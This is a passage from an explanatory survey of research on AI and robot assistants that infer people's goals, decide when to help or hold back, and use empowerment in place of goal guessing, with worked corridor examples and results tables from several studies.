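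Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological because people's actions normally show something about their goals, so they also study a narrower problem. In it, each of the person's actions has a matching helper action, such as opening the door they are about to walk through. The person gains a point if they then take the matching action and loses nothing if they do something else.

A helper can do well by listing the goals that the person's actions haven't ruled out, weighting them by their prior probabilities, and offering the action that suits the largest share. Each refusal then eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. If the refused action suited half or more of it, the refusal rules out all those goals. If it suited less than half, the action the person took instead also suited less than half, because the helper had offered the action that suited the most, and only the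 goals suited by the person's own action remain possible. With eight equally likely goals, the person can refuse help at most three times before the helper knows the goal.

This result helps explain why a program did so well in the 49-cell grid with doors, where a wrong door carried no penalty. It doesn't apply to the corridor, where a wrong opening carries a penalty of 6. The proof also assumes the person never makes a mistake, because one step that doesn't fit the true goal would rule that goal out permanently. Even in this restricted problem, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete if the world has random effects.

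### Planning as if the goal were about to be known

For problems in which help can do harm, Fern and colleagues use a shortcut called *Q-MDP*. The helper solves the planning problem separately for each goal, as though it knew that goal. For each action it could take now, it then averages the resulting costs across goals, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This is the expected-cost rule with C(s, b, g) set to the cost of taking b now and helping perfectly from the next step on, as if all doubt about the goal will disappear after one step.

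This makes waiting look better than it is. Suppose that a wrong opening in the corridor does all its harm at once, and that someone who wants the parcel loses one of the four steps they could have saved if the helper waits one step. A Q-MDP helper values waiting at 3p, because it expects to know the goal by the next step and to open the door only if that is right. Opening now is worth 10p − 6, which is more than 3p only if p is above about 0.86. The helper still opens the door at 0.88, but narrowly. The earlier threshold of 0.6 came from comparing opening now with never opening.

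Fern and colleagues also tried a cruder version, closer to the now-or-never comparison, in which the helper assumes that after its next action the person will finish alone. They tested both versions in a simulated kitchen with eight recipes, where 12 graduate students opened shelves, fetched ingredients, and mixed and heated them. The helper could do most of these things too, but it could not pour, because pouring can't be undone and a participant couldn't simply ignore a wrong pour as they could a wrongly opened door.

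| How the helper looked ahead | Fewest actions needed alone, in total | Actions taken with the helper | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| assumed it would help perfectly afterwards | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |
| assumed the person would finish alone | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |

The first helper tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the rest, while the second acted sooner. This is probably because, as in the corridor arithmetic, a helper that expects to know everything soon sees little point in acting now. The cruder assumption worked better here, probably because fetching an ingredient is seldom a serious mistake when several recipes use it or the person can put it back.

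The third test used 810 real requests to open or save a file, on a computer with 226 folders. The helper suggested three folders and revised its suggestions whenever a simulated person clicked elsewhere. Each request took an average of 1.23 clicks, compared with 1.37 for an existing program that made its suggestions only once and only from folders already used and their parent folders. Part of the gain came from revising the suggestions, and the rest came from considering every folder. The simulated person always took a suggestion that shortened the path, which real users may not do.

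### Why a helper's own idleness is not evidence

So far the person has acted as though the helper weren't there. Someone who expects help behaves differently. For example, they may walk up to a locked door and stand beside it while the helper fetches the key. This looks like a mistake to an observer who assumes the person is working alone.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) models a person who plans for both partners. Its program, CLIPS, plays a two-player version of the maze game with doors, keys and gems. The person wants one of four coloured gems. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The partners can pass keys when side by side. The helper can fetch keys and unlock doors but cannot pick up a gem.

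For each gem, CLIPS works out a joint policy, a softmax rule over what the two of them might do:

π(a, b | s) ∝ exp(−β × C(s, a, b, g))

Here a is the person's action and b is the helper's. CLIPS assumes that the person has such a policy in mind, acts on their half of it, and may describe part of it in words. It considers 33 possible values of β instead of fixing one, so it can also estimate how reliably this person acts. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be if they had a given plan. CLIPS then chooses its action by Q-MDP.

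The joint policy gives a probability for the helper's actions as well as the person's. An outside observer can correctly use both as evidence of the goal, but the helper makes a serious error if it uses its own actions this way. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) modelled an outside observer watching a person and a robot work together, and the model's inferences had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human participants.

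In the corridor example, the helper can go badly wrong by treating its own inaction as evidence of the person's goal. Suppose the helper opens the door straight away nine times in ten under the joint plan for the parcel, and always leaves it alone under the joint plan for quiet. The helper has done nothing so far because it is unsure. If it treats this as evidence, it multiplies the odds of the parcel goal over the quiet goal by 0.1 for every step it has been idle. The table uses the earlier probabilities for the person's own steps.

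| Seen so far | Posterior for the parcel, person's actions only | Posterior for the parcel, helper's idleness counted too |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one step right, helper idle | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| two steps right, helper idle | 0.98 | 0.35 |

In the last column, the posterior falls as the person gets closer to the door. It never reaches 0.6, so the helper stays idle, which lowers the posterior further. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the same problem, in which a helper that hasn't moved concludes that the person must have a goal that requires no help.

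When the helper updates its beliefs about the person's goal, it should leave out the probability of its own actions, because it chose them for its own reasons and the person's plan didn't produce them. Similarly, turning a barometer's needle to "rain" by hand provides no evidence about the weather. In causal statistics, such an action is called an *intervention*. The rest of the update follows the ordinary formula for inverse planning, with the probability of each of the person's actions based on a joint plan. The helper's own actions still matter through the states they lead to. If it has unlocked a door, it should expect the person to walk through, and it learns something if they don't.

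### How much a silent person gives away

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems. In each, the helper saw any actions the person took and then received one instruction, such as a request for a red key when there were three. The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions. Each helper then held its posterior fixed and worked with a simulated person, who followed the joint plan but carried on alone if the helper's behaviour looked ten times likelier to be random than helpful.

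| Evidence the helper used | Probability given to the true gem | Share of its keys and doors that were right | Share of the right keys and doors it chose | Length of the whole task, relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| actions and words | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |

With four gems and equal priors, a helper that had seen nothing would give the true gem a probability of 0.25. Actions alone raised that only to 0.31. This result applies to these 30 problems and is not a general measure of what movement reveals. The researchers wrote the problems to test how well a program understands ambiguous instructions, so they made sure that the words carried information. They allowed only one instruction per problem because more would have made the goal obvious. In some problems the person had not acted at all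 before speaking, so the actions-only helper had no evidence to use.

The actions-only helper was also at a disadvantage because it had to stop learning once it began to help. When the researchers let it keep updating its posterior while the simulated person continued, its share of correct choices rose from 0.43 to 0.88, and the task took only 1.15 times as long as with CLIPS. Most of the disadvantage of having no words to go on in these mazes therefore came from having to decide too early. CLIPS itself gained little from watching longer, since it had already got most of the information it needed from the words.

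The pattern was similar in 25 problems set in VirtualHome, a simulated household where the person might be laying a table or collecting ingredients. The helper gave the true goal a probability of 0.63 when it used both words and actions, 0.37 with words only and 0.25 with actions only. There were 6 to 12 possible goals, so guessing at random would have given the true goal a probability of 0.08 to 0.17. When the actions-only helper could keep watching, its tasks took only 3 per cent longer than those of the CLIPS helper with its posterior fixed.

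A hundred participants also judged the maze problems after seeing both the actions and the instruction. They gave the true gem an average probability of 0.67, and their choices of what the helper should do correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.96. No participants judged the problems without the instruction. Ying and colleagues tested people with and without an instruction, using 60 people in each group and the same animations, and edited some of the paths by hand to make the goal less obvious. The instruction made inferences faster and more certain, and the actions then resolved what the instruction had left ambiguous.

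### Help that suits several goals

A helper that is unsure of the goal can take a smaller, safer action instead of acting fully on a guess or doing nothing. Suppose the helper in the corridor can loosen the stiff door without opening it, which makes no noise and saves the person two of the four steps if they want to go through. Loosening alone is worth 2p, where p is the probability that they do. At p = 0.5, loosening is worth 1, opening is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. Opening is the best choice only when p is above 0.75.

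A helper following the expected-cost rule chooses actions like this without being specifically instructed to. In one of the maze problems, the person asks the helper to unlock a red door when there are two. The first is on the quickest route to the blue gem, the likelier goal, and the second leads to both the blue gem and the green one. CLIPS unlocks the second door. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a helper that sampled a goal from the posterior and then took the best action for that goal. It unlocked the first door 66 per cent of the time, which could put the green gem out of reach.

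Random choice did better in the one maze problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal. CLIPS did the wrong thing every time, while the helper that chose randomly sometimes did the right thing by chance. Over all 30 problems, though, tasks took 9 per cent longer with random choice. Averaging costs over the posterior is a good way to hedge only if the true goal has a reasonable share of the probability.

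Hedging matters more in a household, where there are many more possible goals. In *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021), a helper program first watches a demonstration of the whole task and then helps with the same task in a different home. Later work by the same group removes the demonstration, so the helper has to infer the goal while helping. If it acts on an uncertain guess, it can undo what the person has already finished.

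*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) handles uncertainty about the goal by having the helper look for useful intermediate steps as well as final goals. A neural network compares the current state of the home with its state at the start and proposes 20 possible goals. For each one, a planner predicts what the person will do over the next 15 steps. When the person does something that isn't in a prediction, the program discards that prediction. When none are left, the network proposes 20 more goals.

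The program then scores every *subgoal*, meaning any single fact about the home that it could bring about, such as "the plate is on the kitchen table" or "the person is holding the plate". Leaving out the constant weights, the score is

p × (steps the person would need − steps the helper needs) − steps the helper needs − extra disruption

where p is the share of the remaining predictions that include the subgoal. The term in brackets counts as zero if the helper would be slower than the person. Disruption is how much further the home would end up from its starting state.

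Suppose the person has picked up two forks and may be laying either the kitchen table or the coffee table. Either way, they will be holding plates at some point. The scores below use made-up but plausible numbers and ignore disruption.

| Subgoal | p | Steps for the person | Steps for the helper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plates on the kitchen table | 0.5 | 40 | 12 | 2 |
| plates on the coffee table | 0.5 | 40 | 12 | 2 |
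| plates in the person's hands | 1 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

The helper therefore hands over the plates and lets the person put them where they belong. It doesn't need to work out which table the person wants, because handing over the plates is the most useful thing it can do now in either case.

The disruption term also rewards the helper for undoing actions that turn out to be unnecessary. If the helper picks up a fork and then learns that the person has enough forks, putting it back earns a positive score because it brings the home closer to its starting state. Versions without this term made 11.2 per cent more unnecessary changes to the home, although they were only slightly slower. Unlike a helper that has only a side-effect penalty, this one weighs disruption against the good it expects to do.

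Puig and colleagues tested the program in simulated apartments with five kinds of task, such as stocking a fridge or preparing a meal, and 661 possible goals in all. In one recorded case, a simulated person is laying the kitchen table for three. At step 2 they walk towards the dishwasher, and the program drops goals that involve food elsewhere in the room. When they take a fork at step 8, the program infers that they are laying a table for at least one person, and at the next step the helper makes its first move, towards a plate. The program doesn't identify which table it is until step 10, when the person heads for the kitchen table.

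The researchers measured *speedup*, the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number they need with the helper, minus 1. Someone who takes 100 steps alone and 80 with help has a speedup of 25 per cent. Over 100 test episodes in two apartments that the network had not seen in training, a helper that already knew the goal achieved 129 per cent, more than doubling the person's pace. NOPA achieved a smaller speedup, but it beat every other helper that had to infer the goal, including one that always acted on the most probable goal. Hedging gave NOPA a larger advantage over that helper when the network had learned from only 300 episodes instead of 6,000 and its guesses were worse.

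The researchers also ran 40 trials in which 10 real participants controlled the person in the apartment without knowing which program was helping them. The helpers ranked in the same order as before. NOPA's speedup with real participants did not differ significantly from its speedup with a simulated person, but the test compared only ten episodes and could have missed a sizeable difference.

Newer work also supports considering several goals at once. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model in *MindZero* to propose goals with probabilities, and passed these to NOPA's planner. The speedup for a simulated person was 19.1 per cent when the planner received several goals, but 10.3 per cent when it received only the model's best guess. With 12 real participants, the speedup with several goals was 19.7 per cent.

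Zhang and colleagues also tested helpers in a gridworld where a simulated person is bringing two coloured blocks together. Two much larger language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, gave no speedup. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked up a block before the task ended. The models had to answer without extended reasoning so that the helper could keep pace with the person, and their guesses might have been better with more time. But a helper that switches tasks every time its best guess changes will waste most of its steps, even if many of those guesses are reasonable.

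### Acting to learn the goal

Q-MDP can find actions that suit several goals, but it assigns no value to the information an action provides, so it won't choose an action whose only benefit is information. Suppose the helper in the corridor can ask "Do you want the parcel?" Answering takes the person as much effort as half a step, and asking delays opening the door by one step. At p = 0.5, asking is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1, because the helper will then open the door only for someone who wants it open. Q-MDP calculates values as if the helper will know the goal by the next step anyway, so it values waiting at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the helper doesn't ask.

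Waiting is sensible if the person is about to move, since their next step will probably reveal their goal. But if the person is standing in cell 4 reading a letter, waiting another moment gives the helper no new information. It repeats its calculation, gets the same answer and keeps waiting.

To avoid this, the helper has to plan over its future beliefs. For each action, it considers what the person might do next, how the posterior would change and what it could then do better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend this kind of planning as the next improvement to CLIPS, so that it can ask questions when it is uncertain. A silent helper can also choose its actions partly for what the person's response will reveal, as in Ghose and colleagues' work and in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026).

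Fern and colleagues measured how much a helper that cannot ask questions gains by looking further ahead. They let their program simulate up to three steps of the future, including changes in its posterior, before applying the shortcut. A program that copied the earlier participants' policies stood in for the person. On the grid with doors, the saving in actions rose from 54 to 62 per cent, but the time to choose each action rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen, the saving rose only from 64 to 65 per cent at best.

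Even the gain on the grid may be optimistic, because the helper planned with the same policy that the simulated person followed. Fern and colleagues attribute the small benefit to the fact that people pursuing a goal usually reveal it quickly, whatever the helper does. This is true of someone walking across a grid or collecting ingredients, but much less true of someone who has stopped moving, who may also need help most.

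## Deciding whether any help is wanted

A helper can know someone's goal exactly and still be wrong to step in. The person may be content as they are or may want to do the job alone. The interruption may hinder them more than the help benefits them, or they may be about to succeed anyway.

When people judge help, they consider whether it was needed. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg showed participants clips of two computer-controlled agents on a grid. A red agent had to reach a star before time ran out, and a blue agent could move boxes to help or hinder it. In two of the clips, participants thought blue was about as likely to be helping, and was trying about as hard, in one as in the other. Red needed blue's help to reach the star in only one of these clips, and participants held blue more responsible for red's success in that clip.

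To predict these judgments, the researchers' model combines the probability that blue meant to help with the probability that the outcome would have been different without blue. It estimates the second probability by simulating what red would have done without blue. This may explain the clip in the study by Ullman and colleagues in which a large agent pushes a small one the last step towards a flower. Observers can see that an agent means to help and still think the help made little difference. A helper could run the same simulation before acting to check whether the person needs help.

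### Adding "no help wanted" to the list

A helper that considers only goals it can assist with will always infer that the person wants help. It also needs to consider the hypothesis that the person wants nothing from it.

Suppose that a person is standing still in cell 7 of the corridor, beside the closed door. Before looking, the helper gives a probability of 0.8 to the person resting and 0.2 to their wanting to get through. A resting person is equally likely to be in any of the seven cells, while someone who wants to get through stands by the door with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule gives

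P(wants through | cell 7) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1/7) = 0.61

The person's position has tripled the probability that they want to get through, but they are still quite likely to be resting. Their next action may show which is true. The table gives assumed but plausible probabilities for that next step.

| What the person does next | Probability if they want to get through | Probability if resting | New posterior for wanting to get through |
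|---|---|---|---|
| stands still | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| tries the handle | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.975 |
| walks away from the door | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

As in the earlier corridor examples, continued stillness adds no evidence. The helper must also avoid counting the person's position again at every step. Otherwise, the posterior would rise from 0.61 to 0.91 and then 0.98 while the person just stood there.

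The helper can then apply the expected-cost rule to the posterior. Suppose an open door bothers a resting person as much as it bothers someone who wants quiet. The threshold for opening the stiff door is then still 0.6, and with a posterior of 0.61, opening it is worth only 0.12. If the prior for wanting to get through had been 0.19 instead of 0.20, the helper would have left the door closed, so its decision depends on small differences in its estimate of how often people rest in this corridor. A better plan is to wait one step and open the door only if the person tries the handle. This is worth about 0.87, even though waiting loses one of the four steps that help could save.

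A person who tries the handle may still not want help. Suppose one in four people who want to get through would rather open the door themselves, and they try the handle as often as the others. After seeing someone try it, the helper's posterior is 0.73 for wanting to get through with help, 0.24 for wanting to get through alone and 0.02 for resting. Watching the person struggle for longer won't change the three-to-one ratio between the first two. To change it, the helper needs evidence that differs between the two groups, such as how this person reacted the last time it opened a door for them.

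### When people choose to pass

*Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports a pre-registered experiment in which human helpers could choose to do nothing. Eighty pairs of participants each played ten online games on a grid with three rooms and ten coloured blocks. One participant received one of 48 possible secret goals, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C, and moved one block per turn. After each of these moves, the helper could move a block or pass.

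Helpers passed on nearly a quarter of their turns overall and on more than 40 per cent of their first turns. On later turns they passed less often and made more useful moves. Kumar and Steyvers think the helpers were probably waiting for more evidence about the goal. The participants with the secret goal made it easier to infer. When several first moves would advance it equally, they tended to choose one that ruled out more alternatives. In one layout, for example, moving an uncovered blue block to room C fits six goals, whereas moving a green block off a blue one fits twelve.

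A simple form of the expected-cost rule doesn't reproduce this caution. If a useful move scores 1, a harmful one −1 and passing 0, any move that is more likely to help than harm is better than passing. The researchers therefore tried a second model, in which the helper is more likely to pass when the two most probable goals have similar probabilities. This model matched the helpers' first moves better, but the evidence is modest because the researchers added the rule to explain passing. Passing also lets a helper see another of the person's moves, and the simpler model doesn't include the value of that information.

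These helpers had little reason to doubt that their help was welcome, because the instructions encouraged both players to split the work as much as possible. They may still have been unsure what the goal was, or even what kinds of goal were possible. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people hold back when they don't know how to help, but it shows little about how they judge whether someone would rather be left alone.

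Another experiment removed the uncertainty about the goal. In *Moment-to-moment decisions of when and how to help another person*, Osborn Popp and Gureckis had 314 pairs of participants play 12 rounds of a farming game. One player earned points for red vegetables and the other for purple ones, and each player's score was the number of their own vegetables delivered multiplied by their remaining energy. Walking used energy. Players could pick up each other's vegetables, but the instructions never suggested it. On average, helping was a sacrifice. Players scored about 6 points less in games where they helped and about 30 more in games where their partner helped them.

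The researchers predicted that people would help more when walking used less energy, when they could see their partner's score and when they could carry more than their partner. Only the last prediction was supported in the pre-registered tests, and those tests were inconclusive because the data did not have the distribution the tests required. Later analyses found that the situation at each turn mattered more. Players helped more often when one of their partner's vegetables was nearby and when they had plenty of energy left. They were also more likely to help if their partner had just helped them. Simulated players who always took the nearest vegetable did not show this pattern, so it probably reflects reciprocity and not just the layout of the farm.

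Some of the help in this game was self-interested. Passing a turn used 5 units of energy, so when walking used little energy, a player could save some by fetching a partner's vegetable four cells away instead of passing. Players may also have wanted to finish the round sooner. The game is more informative about when people are willing to help than about when they think their help is wanted.

In *Deciding how to help*, Gureckis argues that people can't decide whether to help before considering how, because the effort depends on what the help involves. One example is the infants who open a cabinet unasked for a man with his hands full. Such a child apparently has to recognise that the man needs help, judge that they can provide it and that nobody else will, infer his goal and choose an action. Someone who doesn't help may want to but not know how, as may have happened in the tasks where the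 infants helped less. A program that learns from human helpers therefore should not treat every failure to help as a sign that help was unwelcome.

### Scoring restraint as well as help

If a test measures only how much a helper contributes, a helper that never stops helping may get the best score. Several recent tests also try to measure restraint, though they differ in what they count as unnecessary help.

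One approach is to penalise the helper for doing things the person can manage alone. *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated household in which a simulated person makes breakfast, makes coffee or tidies a room. The person may be unable to reach high shelves, lift heavy objects or operate an appliance, and the helper has to infer both the goal and these limits. During training, the helper earns 20 points for completing one of the person's goals but loses 30 if the person could have completed that goal alone, so unnecessary help results in a net loss of 10 points.

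The researchers tested helpers in ten new rooms with 14 combinations of task and ability. The table compares three ways of training the same kind of helper. "Necessary help" scores how far the helper limited itself to goals the simulated person couldn't reach alone.

| Penalty for unnecessary help | Tasks completed | Necessary help | Help given when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.488 | 0.455 | 0.496 |
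| added after the helper had learned the tasks | 0.483 | 0.498 | 0.506 |
| present from the start | 0.181 | 0.193 | 0.200 |

A helper trained with the penalty from the start learned to do very little. When the penalty was introduced later in training, the helper became slightly more selective without becoming less useful. In one example, the simulated person can't open a microwave. The helper trained without the penalty opens it and later switches it off, while the one with the late penalty only opens it.

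The improvement in necessary help, from 0.455 to 0.498, is small and hard to interpret. The published formula counts failed tasks as zero, so this score should never exceed the share of tasks completed, but the best helper's score does. The researchers also left out seven combinations in which the simulated person could finish the whole task alone, which are the cases where the right amount of help is none. The penalty also depends on what the person can do, which is only a proxy for whether they want help. People may welcome help with something they can do, such as carrying shopping, or want to keep trying at something they can't, such as opening a jar.

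A helper can also show restraint in when it acts. *Assistance Without Interruption* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced NIABench, a test in which a simulated person follows a fixed script, such as washing and cutting a tomato. The robot must choose one useful action and the step at which to do it, or choose to do nothing. The test has 2,000 training episodes, 5 per cent of which contain no opportunity to help, and seven test tasks. The researchers' trained program saved the simulated person an average of 29.4 steps, and in 81.3 per cent of cases it chose the action that human annotators preferred. The best GPT-4 prompting method tested saved 20.1 steps and chose the preferred action in 63.1 per cent of cases.

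Despite the paper's title, none of its three measures (steps saved, tasks completed and agreement with the annotators) counts interruptions. A separate rule keeps the robot out of the simulated person's way, and the simulated person follows a script, so it can't be distracted. The robot also receives the whole script in advance, so it doesn't have to infer what the simulated person is doing. Each of the seven test tasks contained steps that the robot could save, so the test can't show whether the program would leave someone alone when there was nothing useful to do.

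Patel and Chernova do count the trouble that help causes. In their September 2026 work, a robot operating at the highest level of initiative they define moves household objects. A simulated person follows recorded daily routines, and a language model decides whether the person accepts each move, undoes it or takes the object where they need it. The first column gives the actions the robot saved minus the actions needed to undo its moves. The second gives the actions it disrupted, for example by leaving a cereal bowl in the wrong place. Both are percentages of the number of actions the simulated person would have taken alone.

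| Robot program | Net actions saved | Actions disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| knows what the person will do next | 44.4% | 8.2% |
| GAP, the researchers' own program | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| SLaTe-PRO, an earlier program | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK, an earlier program | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| a language model without the rest of GAP | −174.5% | 62.1% |

STREAK looked slightly better than SLaTe-PRO on fixed recordings, where the person couldn't respond to its moves. With a simulated person who could, it disrupted the fewest actions of any program without information about the future, but it made so many unwanted moves that undoing them took more actions than the person's whole routine.

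GAP acts only when it is confident enough in its prediction. It also learns how often a person builds on each kind of placement and how often they undo it, and it briefly stops repeating a placement they have just rejected. Such evidence could distinguish someone who wants the door opened from someone who would rather do it themselves. GAP's precision, roughly the share of its moves that proved useful, was 0.62 for the simulated person's current goals and 0.53 for goals they had not started. These scores count an unwanted action only as extra movements. They don't include irritation, which may matter more to a real person than having to return a bowl to its shelf.

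Another test includes cases where waiting is the only right answer. In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes*, published in October 2026, a robot arm compares images of a table before and after someone moves an object. A model that processes images and text then infers the next useful move or decides to wait. For example, when a person puts down a peeler, the robot may move a potato to the cutting board. The researchers compared this method with versions that also received a specific instruction or a general request for help.

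| Situation | No request | Specific instruction | General request |
|---|---|---|---|
| one right action (120 events): responded appropriately | 95.0% | 95.8% | 90.8% |
| acting optional (90 events): picked something up | 45.6% | 61.1% | 73.3% |
| only waiting is right (60 events): waited | 76.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |

All three versions did well when there was something useful to do. When there wasn't, the versions with a request acted more often, perhaps because a request implies there is a job to do. In the last row, the difference between the first and second columns is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0052), while the difference between the first and third is borderline (p = 0.053). Even without a request, the robot acted wrongly in nearly a quarter of the cases when there was nothing useful to do. This may be partly because of a time-saving shortcut in the program, which fixes an object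 as the target and removes the option to wait once the model has named that object three times in a row in its reasoning.

When the robot checked the table every two seconds instead of waiting for the person to finish a movement, its share of appropriate responses in the main test fell from 95.0 to 27.5 per cent. But the cases in which the robot should wait test whether it can tell if a useful action exists, not whether it can tell if the person wants help. In one, no available block can complete the sum on the table, and in another, the person puts down a scoop that doesn't suit any of the objects. A robot could pass all these cases and still take over a task that someone enjoys doing, such as peeling potatoes.

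Also in October 2026, *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* reported 60 cases with a small robot called Reachy Mini, divided equally among guidance, warnings and social interaction. On average, the researchers' system acted within 1.3 seconds of the right moment for guidance and warnings and within 2.0 seconds for interaction. On a scale from 0 to 1 for completing the required response, it scored 0.910 for guidance, 0.893 for warnings and 0.849 for interaction, while the best competing models scored 0.821, 0.827 and 0.676. These scores don't measure how often the robot would bother someone who needed nothing.

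In a separate test with recorded video, each system was given its general responsibilities but not the specific event to look for. The new system made 0.18 responses per minute that matched no annotated need, compared with 7.65 for LiveStar, its closest rival in overall accuracy. A low rate of false alarms is not enough to show good judgment, however. Dispider made only 0.05 per minute, mostly because it missed nearly every need. Its F1 score, which combines missed needs and false alarms, was 1.09 per cent. The new system scored 33.45 per cent, which is still far from perfect.

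*PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether people want help. Its 1,507 interactions with service robots test several abilities, including knowing when to approach someone. Some involve people who are reading, using a phone, talking to a companion or just passing by, and a robot loses marks for greeting or advising them without good reason. The benchmark also tests whether a robot gives up politely when someone declines an offer. How robots handle refusals is hard to compare across systems, because a robot that never offers help is never refused. Feng and colleagues evaluated five commercial-style services that process sound and video in real time, and none did consistently well across all the abilities.

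### The dispute over unrequested help

Critics of unrequested help raise concerns that better goal inference would not remove. *A Scenario-Knowledge-Driven Pipeline for Just-in-Time Assistance* (Li, Hara and Ota, 2026) summarises three, citing a review of research on autonomy and robots. Unrequested help can weaken people's sense of control over what they are doing, and the observation it requires can turn into surveillance. A system may also mistake a reasonable departure from the usual procedure for an error.

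Psychological evidence supports the first concern. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) discusses research that distinguishes requested from unrequested help. People often welcome help they ask for, but unrequested help can suggest that the helper thinks they are incompetent or dependent. In a 2022 study the paper cites, unrequested help made recipients feel more threatened, lowered their opinion of the helper and made them less willing to accept help, especially when the helper had higher status. The threat probably depends on the task. Few people take pride in opening a corridor door, but many would mind if a robot took over their cooking.

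Defenders reply that having to ask is also a burden. Patel and Chernova cite research on household labour, in which working out what needs doing and delegating it is itself work. They also cite user studies in which people preferred a robot that learned their habits by watching to one that needed constant instructions, and interviews about domestic work in which the ideal helper notices what needs doing without being told. This is a good argument against making people spell out every chore, but it does less to answer the concern about surveillance, since a robot that learns this way has to watch people a great deal.

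Some people don't ask even when they are stuck. Li and colleagues studied two recordings of participants trying to book tickets at a self-service kiosk, one of whom asked for help after 430 seconds and the other after 865. Their program used signs such as repeated tapping, long pauses and looking around to choose among four responses, in order of how much they expose the user:

- stay silent and keep observing;
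- show that help is available, without addressing the user;
- ask a brief question that the user can easily decline;
- give a hint about the current step, which reveals that the system has been watching closely.

The two participants later watched their recordings and rated how willing they had been to accept help at each point. One participant's willingness peaked about 100 seconds before the program would have asked its first question, and the other's peaked about 240 seconds before. The program would have asked its question well before either participant asked for help, so waiting for a request would have left both of them struggling long after they were ready for help.

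The same recordings also support the critics. One participant remembered feeling happy on finding a button marked "Information", and relieved on finally reaching the next page, but the program still described someone going round in circles. It had registered the screen changes and misread what they meant. In 46 of its 56 assessments, the program judged that help was likely to be needed, or urgently needed. But Li and colleagues chose these two sessions because the participants struggled, so the recordings don't show how often it would judge the same of someone who was doing fine.

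How disruptive an interruption is matters centrally to this disagreement, and the corridor example lets us quantify it. With the posterior at 0.61, suppose the helper asks the person beside the door whether they want to get through. If answering takes as much effort as half a step, asking is worth about 1.3, compared with 0.87 for waiting to see whether they try the handle. But if the question breaks a resting person's concentration and burdens them as much as three steps would, asking is worth only about 0.4, and the helper should keep quiet and watch. The helper could also stand beside the handle and let the person make the next move. That barely disturbs a resting person, but it works only if someone who wants help notices the helper and understands why it is there.

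## Helping without guessing the goal

A helper can also expand what a person is able to do without guessing their goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to wherever it thinks they are going, or it could clear a path and let them walk, which doesn't require knowing the destination.

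In another of their examples, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. The person wants to go through C, but a robot that tries to infer the goal guesses wrong and opens B. A robot that tries to extend what the person can do opens both B and C, and leaves A and D closed because they would add no new options.

### Measuring what someone can do

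Empowerment, the rough measure of how many outcomes a person can bring about, also has an exact definition. For someone in state s who is about to take T actions, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S | s) = max [H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)]

Here A is the sequence of actions, S is the state after the last one, and H is uncertainty in bits. The first H is an observer's uncertainty about the final state, and the second is what remains once the observer knows the actions. The difference, I, is the *mutual information*, or how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what the person could do, not on what they are likely to do.

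If actions have no random effects, knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the final state, so the second H is zero. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of final states the person can reach.

Suppose a person stands in the middle of a five-by-five grid with a heavy block on each side. They can stay put or step in four directions, but they can't move the blocks. The helper pushes the block above them one cell further up.

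| Steps ahead (T) | Cells in reach before | Empowerment before | Cells in reach after | Empowerment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 2 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1 | 0 bits | 4 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 1 | 0 bits | 8 | 3 bits |

The same push appears more valuable the further ahead the helper looks. The designer has to choose how far ahead it looks, T, and a bad choice can make the helper get in the person's way.

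### The trapped person

Du and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld with a simulated person who always moved as directly as possible towards a goal cell. The helper could see the person and the blocks but not the goal, and could move blocks into adjacent free cells. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and counting the different places where the person and the blocks ended up. The researchers ran 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

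The person started either in the centre with four blocks around them or in a corner behind two blocks. For comparison, other helpers inferred the person's goal.

| Helper | Success from centre | Steps from centre | Success from corner | Steps from corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.10 |
| infers it from two candidates, including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
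| infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 | 92% | 4.51 |
| infers it with every cell as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 | 100% | 5.24 |

The step counts cover only successful trials, so the low figure of 2.27 leaves out the half of the trials in which the person never arrived.

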